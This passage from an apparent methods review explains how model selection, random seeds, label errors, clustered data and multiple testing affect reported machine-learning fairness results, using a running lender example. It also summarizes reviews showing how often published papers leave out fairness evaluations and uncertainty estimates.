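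*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) also found that most specialized fairness methods for image models did not significantly outperform ordinary training. It compared a carefully tuned ordinary model with 13 alternatives on seven datasets, allowing 100 to 200 hyperparameter searches for each combination of method and dataset and using over 10,000 hours on high-end GPUs. The most consistent improvement came from RandAugment, which randomly alters training images and was not designed for fairness.

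The team also used the benchmark to compare the effects of the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the model during training), the batch size and the model size. The optimizer had the largest effect in 23 of 35 combinations of dataset and measure. A paper that uses the same optimizer for every method may therefore favor the methods that work well with that optimizer.

Even this careful comparison uses two selection rules. Tan and colleagues choose the ordinary model by a version of DTO based on each group's performance. For the other methods, they first look for models that perform better than the ordinary one for both groups, then choose the one with the smallest difference between groups. This fits their question of whether a method can improve fairness without harming anyone, but the ordinary model is never selected by the rule used for the other methods.

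### Choosing on the test data

If a team uses the same data to choose a model and to report its fairness, the reported figure will tend to overstate how fair the model is. Suppose 100 candidate models are equally fair, but their measured fairness varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.02. If these errors are independent and normally distributed, the best-looking candidate will seem about 0.05 fairer than it is. With 10 candidates, the exaggeration is about 0.03. A team that tried more candidates would therefore report a better result without having a fairer model. In practice the exaggeration is usually smaller, because the candidates share the same test data and their errors are correlated.

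The same problem affects trade-off curves. A team that uses test results to decide which models are on the frontier will tend to keep models that scored well by chance.

Choosing on separate validation data removes this bias from the test result, but the chosen method may not do as well on the test data. Tan and colleagues found that on the validation data, RandAugment and DFR, which retrains only a model's last layer, each outperformed the ordinary model for both groups on all seven datasets. On the test data, RandAugment still did so on all seven, but DFR on only two.

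The benefit of a selection rule can disappear in the same way. For another method, GroupDRO, Tan and colleagues compared their rule with choosing the model that performed best overall. On one set of skin images, their rule reduced the performance gap between people with lighter and darker skin from 3.55 to 1.92 points. On another, it increased the gap between younger and older patients from 4.33 to 4.98 points.

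A paper should say which data the authors used to choose the model, and whether they overlap with the data used for the reported result. Publishing the validation results also helps. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) found that every method it compared was less fair on test data than on training data, so readers can't judge a figure without knowing which data it comes from.

### When a repeated audit recommends something else

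Even a fully specified rule can give unstable recommendations. Tomar simulated audits for choosing among an ordinary model and four mitigation methods. The audits covered four prediction tasks based on US census data, 28 ways of splitting the data for each task, five seeds and four selection criteria. Tomar then hid some or all of the protected labels from the methods and checked whether the recommendation changed.

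When labels were missing, the audit's recommendation changed in 37.3% of 22,400 comparisons. It changed more often, in 53.8% of cases, when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different seed, so the first figure alone doesn't show that missing labels make audits unreliable. Two audits that picked at random among the five candidates would disagree 80% of the time.

Many of the changes were between nearly tied candidates. Only 18.1% of the comparisons had a changed recommendation with a margin of at least one percentage point in both audits.

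The recommendation changed most often, in 60.2% of cases, when the methods had no labels. Much of this came from identical candidates. Without labels, two of the mitigation methods produce exactly the same results as the ordinary model, "ERM". Tomar's rule breaks exact ties by accuracy and then by alphabetical order, so it always ranked ERM above the two methods that matched it. An audit that had recommended reweighing with complete labels could therefore switch to ERM even though, without labels, the two were the same model. Counting identical candidates as one reduced the rate to 43.7%.

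An audit's baseline instability also depends partly on which candidates the auditor includes. When Tomar kept only three of the five candidates, the rate of change between seeds fell from 53.8% to 39.8%.

The rule also includes an eligibility filter, which decides which candidates the auditor may recommend. For one of the four criteria, Tomar allows only methods whose accuracy is at most one percentage point below the ordinary model's. This filter greatly changes the results for threshold optimization, a form of postprocessing. When that method reduced a race or sex difference, it also made things worse for intersectional groups in 94.2% of cases. Only 1.7% of those reductions passed the accuracy filter, and among them the rate was 61.7%, too close to the 55.0% found when comparing ordinary models with different seeds to show a real effect.

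The method's harm was also less targeted than one might infer from the 94.2%. On average, it lowered accuracy by 13.3 points for both the whole population and the worst-off intersectional group, so Tomar describes the result as levelling down. However, the worst-off group changed more often than chance would explain. When threshold optimization lowered that group's accuracy, a different group became the worst off in 73.4% of cases, compared with 58.4% between ordinary models with different seeds.

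Part of the accuracy loss comes from the choice of candidates. Tomar's version of threshold optimization enforces equalized odds and maximizes the average of the true positive and true negative rates, while the other methods maximize plain accuracy. Cruz and Hardt's work suggests that less strict versions would have lost less accuracy, and more of them might have passed the filter.

The comparison between 37.3% and 53.8% is limited because Tomar kept the same people in the data when hiding labels, but changing the seed also changed the people. The 53.8% therefore includes sampling variation as well as randomness in the methods. A rerun on the same people would probably change the recommendation less often, perhaps in fewer than 37.3% of cases. Tomar therefore claims only that hiding labels changed recommendations less than rerunning the whole audit did. The experiment also hid labels only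 from the mitigation methods, and always used complete labels to measure fairness and choose the winner. A real auditor with missing labels would have trouble with those steps too.

### What authors should state

Authors can describe their choice in a few sentences that another team could follow without guessing. *Deep Fair Learning*, for example, tries nine values of its trade-off setting and picks the candidate with the lowest average of two fairness measures on validation data, among those that meet its limit on accuracy. It applies the same rule to every fairness method, and if no candidate meets the limit, it picks the most accurate one.

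For the lender, a complete description might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidate set | The ordinary model and four strengths of one mitigation method, with 20 checkpoints each |
| Search budget | 50 hyperparameter choices per strength; 40 hours of computing for the mitigation method and 10 for the ordinary model |
| Selection data | 10,000 borrowers who are in neither the training data nor the test data |
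| Rule | Smallest maximum difference in true positive rates |
| Tolerance | Accuracy at most 1 percentage point below the ordinary model's; if no mitigated model qualifies, keep the ordinary model |
| Tie-breaker | Higher accuracy, then the weaker mitigation |

The authors should also say whether any candidates make identical predictions, and give the ordinary model's results next to those of the chosen one.

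Where possible, researchers should publish the accuracy and group results of every candidate model, on both validation and test data. This requires no extra training because the models already exist. Cruz and Hardt released such results for all the models they trained. Readers who would accept a larger loss of accuracy, or none, can then choose a model by their own rule. Researchers still need to name one model before testing, because a lender can use only one, and because a reader who picks the best model from a published test curve will overstate its fairness, just as the researchers would have.

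## How much of the difference could be chance?

The lender's model approved 12 of group D's 20 good borrowers. If it had approved three more, D's rate would have been 0.75, the same as group B's. A difference of three people could easily be due to chance, and the choice of people is only one source of chance.

| Source of uncertainty | What would change in a repeat | Does a bootstrap over test cases capture it? |
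|---|---|---|
| Sampling of people | Which borrowers are in the test data | Yes |
| Train–test split | Which borrowers the model learns from, and which ones test it | Only the testing part |
| Training seed | The trained model | No |
| Label errors | Which borrowers count as having repaid | No |

The bootstrap is the most common way to estimate uncertainty. A computer draws people at random from the test set to make a new one of the same size, in which some people appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the metric and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows roughly how much the metric would vary between samples of people. It doesn't account for retraining the model or for errors in the recorded outcomes, because every repeat uses the same model and outcomes.

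Which sources of variation matter depends on the claim. A lender that wants to know whether the model it already uses is unfair does not need to consider what other random seeds would have produced. A researcher who claims that a mitigation method reduces unfairness has to train several models, because the claim covers all the models the method might produce.

### An interval for 20 borrowers

If a group has $n$ good borrowers and the model approves a share $p$ of them, the standard error of that share is

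$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This is the typical distance between the measured rate and the rate in the whole population.

| Group | True positive rate | Good borrowers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1,000 | 0.013 |
| B | 0.75 | 400 | 0.022 |
| C | 0.70 | 100 | 0.046 |
| D | 0.60 | 20 | 0.110 |

The standard error of the difference between A and D is $\sqrt{0.013^2+0.110^2}$, or about 0.11. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.42. The data are consistent with no difference and with a difference twice as large as the measured one.

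This calculation assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, which is a rough approximation with 20 people. Newcombe's method, a standard alternative that works better in small samples, gives an interval from 0.02 to 0.41. Unlike the first interval, this one excludes zero, so a result reported only as "not significant" may depend on the choice of formula.

The smaller differences in the table are better established than the largest one. An evaluator who reports only the largest difference often reports the one with the weakest evidence. The difference between A and B is only 0.05, but its interval (0.001 to 0.099) excludes zero. The interval for A and C (0.007 to 0.193) also excludes zero.

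The interval for A and D also assumes that the evaluator chose these two groups in advance, but the maximum difference compares whichever groups turn out to have the highest and lowest rates. If all four groups had the same true rate of 0.778, the largest difference would still average about 0.10, and it would reach 0.20 about 7% of the time. A chi-squared test of whether all four rates could be equal makes better use of the large groups and gives a p-value of about 0.008. The lender therefore has fairly good evidence that the rates differ, but little idea of how badly the model treats group D.

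More data would reduce the uncertainty, but halving a standard error takes four times as many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 from group A, the lender would need about 50 good borrowers from group D. For a difference of 0.10, it would need about 190.

Some groups are too small for any disadvantage to be statistically significant. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that if a model rejects 90% of the population, a group needs at least 35 people before a disadvantage can be significant, even if the model rejects every member.

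Their method uses the normal approximation only when there are at least 30 positive and 30 negative decisions both inside the group and outside it. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian calculation, which starts with all possible rates equally likely, updates them with the counts, and draws thousands of plausible rates from the result. Group C, with 70 approvals and 30 rejections, would just qualify for the normal approximation, but Group D would not.

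Ferrara and colleagues compared this method with the common practice of calling any difference above 0.1 unfair. They randomly split the COMPAS data into training and test sets 20 times. For one small group, the difference exceeded the fixed cut-off in about half of the splits, while their test gave the same result every time. On the Adult data, the difference for a large group was clearly not due to chance, but the cut-off missed it because it was below 0.1.

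Their test checks only whether a difference is exactly zero, so a trivial difference becomes statistically significant if the sample is large enough, and a serious one is missed if the sample is very small. A confidence interval shows which of these has happened.

### Why aggregates exaggerate differences

When an evaluator combines the groups' rates into one fairness number, the errors in those rates don't cancel out. Even if four groups have identical true rates, chance will push some measured rates up and others down, so any measure of how far apart they are will be above zero.

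Lum and colleagues worked out the size of this bias for the variance. Let $M_g$ be the measured rate of group $g$, $\mu_g$ its true rate and $\sigma_g$ its standard error. Each measured rate is the true rate plus an error, $M_g=\mu_g+e_g$, so its distance from the average has two parts:

$$M_g-\bar M=(\mu_g-\bar\mu)+(e_g-\bar e).$$

The variance squares these distances and adds them up. If the errors are independent and average zero, the products of the two parts also average zero, which leaves the squares. The squared errors add up to $\frac{G-1}{G}\sum_g\sigma_g^2$ on average, where $G$ is the number of groups. Dividing by $G-1$ gives

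$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}]=\text{true variance}+\frac{1}{G}\sum_g\sigma_g^2.$$

The observed variance therefore overstates the true variance by the average sampling variance. For the lender, the four sampling variances are 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.0021 and 0.0120, which average about 0.0037. The observed variance is 0.0073, so about half of it is probably noise, and four fifths of that noise comes from group D. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.0036. This correction is right on average but can be wrong in any one case, and it sometimes gives a negative number, which Lum and colleagues replace with zero.

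No such simple formula exists for most other aggregates, so the team simulated them. They divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups and calculated six measures, including the maximum difference and the mean gap. All six were too high on average, and the bias grew as people were split into more, smaller groups. So if the data had 15 age groups and 40 languages, a model that was equally unfair by age and by language would look less fair by language.

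### Why a plain bootstrap fails

A bootstrap doesn't remove this bias. It adds a second helping of it, because each resample varies randomly around the measured rates, which already vary randomly around the true ones. The variance of a bootstrapped rate around a true rate $\mu$ is

$$\frac{2\mu(1-\mu)}{n}-\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n^2},$$

which is almost twice the ordinary sampling variance.

In the lender's data, the variance between groups is 0.0073, but it averages about 0.0110 across bootstrap samples. Subtracting the sampling variance once lowers that average only to about 0.007, close to the uncorrected 0.0073. The double-corrected estimator subtracts the whole expression above, averaged over groups, from the variance in every bootstrap sample. For the lender, this gives about 0.004 on average. The middle 95% of the corrected values form the interval.

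Lum and colleagues checked how often such intervals contain the true variance, which should be 95% of the time. These are their results for 100 groups of 50 people:

| True rates of the groups | No correction | One correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

When the groups were truly equal, the ordinary bootstrap wrongly found a difference every time.

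The correction also changed a conclusion on the Adult data. The team trained a model to predict income, with an accuracy of 87.3%, and compared five race groups, eight age groups and their 40 combinations. The smallest race group made up 0.9% of the test data and the oldest age group 0.1%. True positive rates seemed to differ between groups with the uncorrected intervals, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The results therefore no longer show that the model treats these groups unequally, though they don't prove equal treatment, since large differences could go undetected in groups this small.

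### The same system, trained again

Retraining a model with a new seed can change its fairness even if its accuracy stays the same. It can also change which method an audit recommends, as it did in Tomar's experiments.

The most detailed recent measurement comes from speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) took a language model that transcribes speech and trained it further on 460 hours of recorded English. To compare the effect of the random seed with that of a real design choice, they varied both the seed and how strongly the system compresses audio before the language model processes it. They tested five compression levels with one seed, six seeds at the standard level, and every combination of three seeds and three levels, which took 14 different training runs in all. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed could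 affect only the order of the training data and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Their main fairness metric, the normalized gap, is the highest group error rate minus the lowest, divided by the overall error rate.

The error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served ethnic group, varied by 4.68 percentage points across the six seeds. A bootstrap over the test recordings for a single run gave a 95% interval only 1.76 points wide. This comparison probably understates the effect of the seed, because the range of six results usually covers less than 95% of the results that different seeds could produce.

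In the nine runs that crossed seeds with compression, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variance in the normalized gap by ethnicity, and compression for 8.3%. Compression instead accounted for 87.5% of the variance for gender and 90.8% for age. Seeds also mattered less when the training data was more varied. The seed had a larger effect than compression on 23 of 30 combinations of attribute and metric with 460 hours of training data, but on only 6 with the more varied 960 hours.

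Ordinary accuracy checks would not have revealed the problem. The six models' error rates differed by 0.04 points on held-out recordings similar to the training data, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection of volunteers' recordings. A larger test set would not have helped either. When the team expanded its accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the bootstrap interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds hardly changed.

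If single runs vary between seeds with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. A difference therefore has to exceed $1.96\sqrt2\,\sigma$, or about $2.77\sigma$, to stand out from seed variation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$, a researcher needs about $2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2/d^2$ seeds for each system. Ginjala and colleagues calculated both:

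| Attribute and measure | Standard deviation across seeds | Smallest single-run difference that stands out | Seeds to detect a difference of 0.5 | Seeds to detect a difference of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, normalized gap | 0.108 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethnicity, highest-to-lowest ratio | 0.278 | 0.77 | 5 | 2 |
| Gender, highest-to-lowest ratio | 0.193 | 0.53 | 3 | 1 |
| Accent, highest-to-lowest ratio | 1.219 | 3.38 | 94 | 24 |

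One seed is enough in the first row only because 0.5 is a very large difference in normalized gap. By the same formula, detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 19 seeds. The accent figure partly reflects overall accuracy, since the ratio had a 0.94 correlation with the overall error rate.

These numbers are rough because six runs are too few to measure a standard deviation well. If results are normally distributed across seeds, the 0.30 threshold could plausibly be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.73. The threshold also applies only to one family of models under one kind of training. Researchers working with other models or training methods would have to measure their own $\sigma$.

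### When does the seed matter?

Small groups seem to be the main reason that fairness varies more than accuracy between random seeds. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained small neural networks 50 times on US census data to predict income. High-income women were the smallest group in the data, and the share whose predictions changed late in training was almost twice as large as in any other group.

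The order of the training data caused most of the variation. When 50 runs had the same data order but different starting weights, their fairness rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. With the same starting weights and different orders, the correlation was 0.04. Ginjala and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since 78% of the variation in their main measure remained after they switched off dropout.

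Fairness also changed from one pass through the data to the next within a single run. Ganesh and colleagues therefore suggest saving compute by using the checkpoints from one run instead of training many times. In their tests, the two approaches gave very similar distributions. They used checkpoints from passes 100 to 300, long after accuracy had settled, so the method doesn't work for a large model that passes through its training data only once. It also gives researchers 200 models to choose from, and reporting only the fairest would hide the variation the method is meant to measure.

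Seed variation can make it impossible to rank models by fairness even when their ranking by accuracy is clear. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) trained three image models five times each on photographs of faces. The models kept the same order on average precision, a measure of accuracy, but the confidence intervals for their differences in false positive rates overlapped too much to show which was fairest.

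Some systems barely depend on the seed. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested a postprocessing method for a system that gives early warnings about students. The method changed 706 predictions by residency with each of 20 seeds, and the groups' rates by gender and residency did not vary. Running more seeds there wouldn't be useful. But a standard deviation of zero across seeds doesn't make a result precise, because every run used the same test data and the result could differ on another sample of students.

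The same mistake is easy to make with less extreme results. Suppose the lender trains its model with five seeds and gets true positive rates for group D of 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65. The standard deviation is only about 0.035, but all five models were tested on the same 20 borrowers, so the standard error from sampling is still about 0.11.

Papers also need to explain what their seeds control. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) discloses that changing its seed, like changing the seed in Tomar's audits, also changes the train–test split. Without such a note, readers could not tell whether a spread of 0.04 came from unstable training or from testing on different people.

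### Wrong labels

Label errors affect small groups most. Suppose a clerk wrongly recorded two defaulters in group D as good borrowers, and the model had rejected both. D's true positive rate should then be 12 out of 18, or 0.67, instead of 0.60. The same two mistakes in group A would change its rate by less than 0.002.

Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics*, tested the effect of label errors by flipping up to 30% of the labels in test data while keeping the model fixed. They mainly looked at calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual frequencies. On an income prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least 20%. The smallest group's calibration error changed by a larger percentage than the largest group's on every dataset. When they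 flipped training labels instead, even 5% changed small groups' results considerably.

These flips were random, whereas real label errors often run in one direction. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) trained models on data with labels biased against one group, and repeated each experiment ten times. Label bias harmed equal opportunity more than underrepresentation did. Even when label bias was fairly weak, the disadvantaged group got better results if the training data left that group out altogether.

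Error bars calculated across repetitions don't capture a systematic error like this. Evaluators can roughly estimate its size by checking a sample of each group's labels against a more reliable source, then recalculating the fairness metric using the error rates they find.

### Resample patients, not images

A bootstrap needs independent units. A hospital may have several X-rays of the same patient, and a model that misreads one will often misread the others. If an evaluator resamples images as though they came from different people, the confidence interval will be too narrow.

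With $m$ images per patient and a correlation of $\rho$ between a patient's results, the sampling variance grows by a factor of about $1+(m-1)\rho$. With four images per patient and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so 1,000 images contain only as much information as 400 independent ones. Resampling patients, with all of each patient's images kept together, accounts for this correlation.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two US hospitals. They compared each difference between the best and worst groups with what chance would produce if all groups were equal, and corrected for the number of models. No model showed a significant race difference in how well it ranked sick patients above healthy ones. But at the decision threshold shared by all groups, false positive rates differed significantly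 by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other, with median differences of 12 and 6 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition. Chance therefore doesn't explain every difference, and these results suggest looking for a solution in the threshold.

Sometimes the data lack the information needed to resample correctly. Ginjala and colleagues resampled speakers instead of recordings for their accent test, and the intervals hardly changed, because most speakers had contributed only one or two recordings. They could not repeat this check for their ethnicity test, because its dataset doesn't identify speakers. When speakers are known, *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) also suggests mixed-effects regression, which separates variation between speakers from differences between groups.

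Cross-validation creates a similar problem. It divides the data into $K$ parts and tests each part on a model trained on the others, so the models share most of their training data and their results are correlated. *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment* (Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues, 2023) adjusts for this by adding up each group's confusion matrices and dividing the counts by $1+(K-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation. With ten parts and a correlation of 0.1, the lender's 1,520 good borrowers would count as 800. In the paper's 10,000 repetitions of ten-part cross-validation on German Credit, each dividing the data differently, the fairness results varied more than accuracy did.

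### Testing many groups

The lender's four groups form six pairs. Two of the six differences, A–B and A–C, have 95% intervals that exclude zero. After a Bonferroni correction for six tests, all six intervals include zero. The chi-squared test of all four groups together is still significant, because showing which pairs differ is harder than showing that some difference exists.

The Bonferroni correction becomes very strict with dozens of groups. A common alternative is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that the evaluator flagged by mistake. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $i$ for which

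$$p_{(i)}\le \frac{i}{m}\,q,$$

and flags the groups up to that rank. Here $q$ is the share of false flags the evaluator will accept.

In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) used false discovery control on 58 overlapping groups in COMPAS, defined by race, gender and age. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the overall rate, and allowed 10% of the flags to be wrong. The five-point margin avoids flagging differences too small to matter.

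They recommend a stricter standard for certifying that a model is fair to a group, because a false certificate does more harm than a false alarm. The standard is that the confidence bounds for all groups should hold at the same time. Their method finds the largest error across all groups in each bootstrap sample and sets the margins from the distribution of these maximums. It rescales the errors first, because noise in tiny groups would otherwise make the margins uselessly wide for every group. An auditor can then pick any group after seeing the results without invalidating the bounds.

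Even after correcting for multiple comparisons, the choice of test can affect how many real violations an audit finds. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 people each and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to several tests. A newly proposed test found more of the real violations than the usual t-test, especially when the data were skewed.

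### Comparing two models

When two models are tested on the same people, much of the same chance variation affects both results. Group C has 100 good borrowers, of whom the current model approves 70 and the rival model 55. If the evaluator treats these as separate samples, the difference of 0.15 in approval rates has an interval from 0.02 to 0.28. But if both models approve the same 50 people, the current model approves 20 others, and the rival approves five others, the models disagree about only 25 people. A paired calculation then gives a narrower interval, from 0.06 to 0.24.

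To compare two models on a fairness aggregate, the evaluator can calculate the aggregate for both models on each bootstrap sample of people and record the difference. Checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute, because it ignores the fact that both models were evaluated on the same people.

The same idea applies to seeds. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* trained an ordinary model and a model with a mitigation method on European Court of Human Rights judgments, using the same five seeds for both. With the first seed, the method seemed to improve F1 by about 0.013, but the average change over all five was −0.014. A paired bootstrap of demographic parity found no clear change for most of the seven legal articles that had enough cases to test.

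Five seeds also limit which tests are useful. A signed-rank test uses the signs of the paired differences and their ranking by size. Five pairs have $2^5=32$ possible patterns of signs, so even if all five differences point the same way, the two-sided p-value is $2/32=0.0625$. No result could reach the usual 5% level, though a sixth seed would have made that possible.

With enough data, researchers can also ask whether a difference is large enough to care about. Barrainkua and colleagues define a margin within which two methods count as practically equal. They then estimate the probability that the difference falls within that margin, and the probability that either method is better on both accuracy and fairness. "There is a 70% chance that these methods are practically equal" is more useful than "the difference was not significant", which could also mean that the test was too small to detect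 a difference.

### What to report

The group counts matter most, because readers can use them to calculate standard errors and correct the variance themselves. Readers cannot work out the variation between seeds or the overlap between two models' decisions from these counts, so authors have to publish that information separately. Ideally, they would publish a file with every model's prediction for every test case, where privacy allows.

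Authors should also define their error bars. In "0.20 ± 0.04", the 0.04 could be a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a confidence interval. If it is the standard deviation over five seeds, the standard error of the mean is about 0.018 and the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.05 in each direction.

For the lender, a full statement could be as short as this:

> The model approved 800 of 1,000 good borrowers in group A, 300 of 400 in B, 70 of 100 in C and 12 of 20 in D. Each borrower appears once. The largest difference, between A and D, is 0.20 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.41 by Newcombe's method, not adjusted for selecting the groups with the highest and lowest rates). No pairwise difference remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests. Across ten models trained with different seeds on the same data split, the largest difference ranged from 0.14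 to 0.27. Comparisons with the rival model use 2,000 paired bootstrap samples of borrowers.

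## How often are these details missing from published work?

Few researchers publish a statement as complete as the one for the lender. Most papers on predictive models seem to contain no fairness evaluation, and authors who include one often leave out details that readers need to interpret it.

A review may record "not reported" both for papers with no fairness evaluation and for papers with an incomplete one, but these are different problems. A hospital that reads a paper with no evaluation at least knows that it has no result, while an incomplete evaluation gives it a number that it may wrongly compare with results from elsewhere.

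### Papers with no fairness evaluation

Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, reviewed 45 influential papers from high-impact journals on models that predict cardiovascular disease or severe COVID-19. The 23 cardiovascular papers were published from 2013 to 2023 and had each been cited more than 100 times. The 22 COVID-19 papers were published from 2021 to 2023 and had lower citation cut-offs. None of the 45 used a fairness metric. The reviewers had hoped to find more use of these metrics in the COVID-19 papers, since those models were built after the metrics had become well known.

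Some authors did compare groups, and Rountree and colleagues describe such comparisons as "somewhat common". For example, some reported how well a model ranked patients by risk for women and men separately, but the reviewers did not count this as a fairness metric. Zero out of 45 is therefore a poor estimate of how many authors checked for unequal performance. Many could not have checked for differences by race, because 21 of the 45 papers had no data on race or ethnicity.

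Gulyás-Oldal, Gálóczi and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition in *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*. They reviewed models for managing antimicrobial resistance and counted any comparison of performance across patient characteristics. Only five of 80 papers (6%) made one. They chose the 80 from 725 eligible studies published from 2016 to 2026, favoring highly cited papers and those that had tested their models on outside data or in practice. Such papers are probably more careful than average, so the share in the whole field may be even lower.

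The pattern is similar outside medicine. In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) sampled 200 papers from leading language processing, computer vision and medical imaging conferences between 2017 and 2021. They found no fairness analyses in the 195 papers that evaluated a model.

### Papers with an incomplete evaluation

Three reviews counted missing details in fairness research. In their 2024 review, Simson and colleagues counted each paper's use of one dataset as an experiment, so a paper that used five datasets counted five times. For each experiment, they checked whether a reader could work out the target variable, the protected attributes and the input features from the paper, its supplements and any source code. They graded each detail as clear, guessable by someone who knows the dataset, or missing.

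Wang and Russakovsky checked how often fairness papers include error bars. They searched for papers from 2015 onwards at two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and at the fairness conference FAccT. They took the first 25 results for each conference and dropped papers where error bars would not be relevant, leaving 48.

In the most recent count, *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, Alluhaibi (2026) scored 87 publications from January 2019 to August 2026 on a ten-item index of reporting completeness, giving one point for each item reported explicitly. A second assessor checked the scores.

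The table combines these counts with those for papers that had no fairness evaluation. It gives the number of papers or experiments in which each detail was missing.

| Detail | Missing in | Sample | What counted as missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any fairness metric | 45 of 45 (100%) | Rountree and colleagues: influential clinical risk models, 2013–2023 | No fairness metric, even if the authors compared groups |
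| Any comparison by patient characteristics | 75 of 80 (94%) | Gulyás-Oldal and colleagues: antimicrobial resistance models, 2016–2026 | No such comparison in the full text |
| Target variable | 41 of 262 (16%) | Simson and colleagues: fairness experiments on tabular data, 2014 to mid-2021 | Not enough information in the paper, supplements or code |
| Protected attributes | 23 of 262 (9%) | Simson and colleagues, same sample | Same rule |
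| Protected attributes | 0 of 87 (0%) | Alluhaibi: publications on bias in diagnostic AI, 2019–2026 | Not stated explicitly |
| Input features | 98 of 262 (37%), and guesswork in 34 more (13%) | Simson and colleagues, same sample | Not enough information in the paper, supplements or code |
| Source code for the experiments | 172 of 280 (61%) | Simson and colleagues, including experiments without a prediction task | None found, or code that did not match the experiments |
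| Source, coding and missingness of demographic data | 61 of 87 (70%) | Alluhaibi, same sample | Not stated explicitly |
| Size of every group | 15 of 87 (17%) | Alluhaibi, same sample | Same rule |
| Results for combinations of attributes | 68 of 87 (78%) | Alluhaibi, same sample | Same rule |
| Whether the data split kept each patient's images together | 46 of 87 (53%) | Alluhaibi, same sample | Same rule |
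| Formal definition of the fairness metric | 32 of 87 (37%) | Alluhaibi, same sample | Metric only named |
| Decision threshold and how the authors chose it | 56 of 87 (64%) | Alluhaibi, same sample | Not stated explicitly |
| Uncertainty of group results | 49 of 87 (56%) | Alluhaibi, same sample | No confidence interval or standard error |
| Error bars on fairness metrics | 25 of 48 (52%) | Wang and Russakovsky: fairness papers, 2015 to about 2021 | At least one table or graph without them |
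| Error bars on any metric | 169 of 195 (87%) | Hutchinson and colleagues: general machine-learning papers, 2017–2021 | No error bars of any kind |
| Effect of mitigation on both fairness and accuracy | 65 of 87 (75%) | Alluhaibi, same sample | Not reported for the same patients |
| Plan for monitoring fairness over time | 80 of 87 (92%) | Alluhaibi, same sample | Not described |

Repeating an experiment requires knowing its target, protected attributes and features. Between 37% and 62% of the experiments in the sample from Simson and colleagues were missing one or more of these details. The upper figure assumes that no experiment was missing more than one. Source code would often supply the missing details, but most authors had not published code that matched their experiments.

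These counts show whether a paper reported a detail, not whether the detail was correct. Seven of the 80 papers on antimicrobial resistance used the term "external validation" for a random split of a single dataset, and a reviewer with a simple checklist would have given them credit for external validation.

### Error bars

Wang and Russakovsky failed a paper if even one table or graph showed a fairness metric without error bars, unless the result appeared fully deterministic. The 25 papers that failed may therefore include some with error bars elsewhere. However, the reviewers chose prestigious conferences because they expected unusually good reporting there, so the wider literature could be worse. With only 48 papers, the 95% interval for the failure rate would run from 38% to 66% even if the sample were random.

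Hutchinson and colleagues used a looser standard, counting any error bars, confidence intervals or variation across runs, but found them in only 26 of 195 papers (13%). Fairness researchers therefore seem to report uncertainty more often than machine-learning researchers in general.

Reporting also varied by field:

| Conference | Papers with error bars |
|---|---|
| ACL (language processing) | 10 of 97 (10%) |
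| CVPR (computer vision) | 6 of 73 (8%) |
| MICCAI (medical imaging) | 10 of 25 (40%) |

The medical imaging figure is close to the 44% that Alluhaibi found for group results in diagnostic AI. Medical journals have long expected confidence intervals, which may explain part of the difference.

None of these reviewers recorded which source of variation the error bars covered, so they counted a bootstrap over test patients the same as the spread across five training seeds.

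### What does 4.6 out of 10 mean?

The publications that Alluhaibi scored reported an average of 4.6 of the ten items. Five reported at least eight, and none reported all ten. Alluhaibi describes the index as a summary of reporting, not a validated measure of quality. The result also depends on how the review selected and scored publications.

Alluhaibi read 250 publications in full and excluded 92 because their results were not broken down by demographic or other patient groups. Almost any publication that met this requirement would name its protected attributes, and all 87 included publications did, which earned them the first point. Without this item, the average score is 3.6 out of 9.

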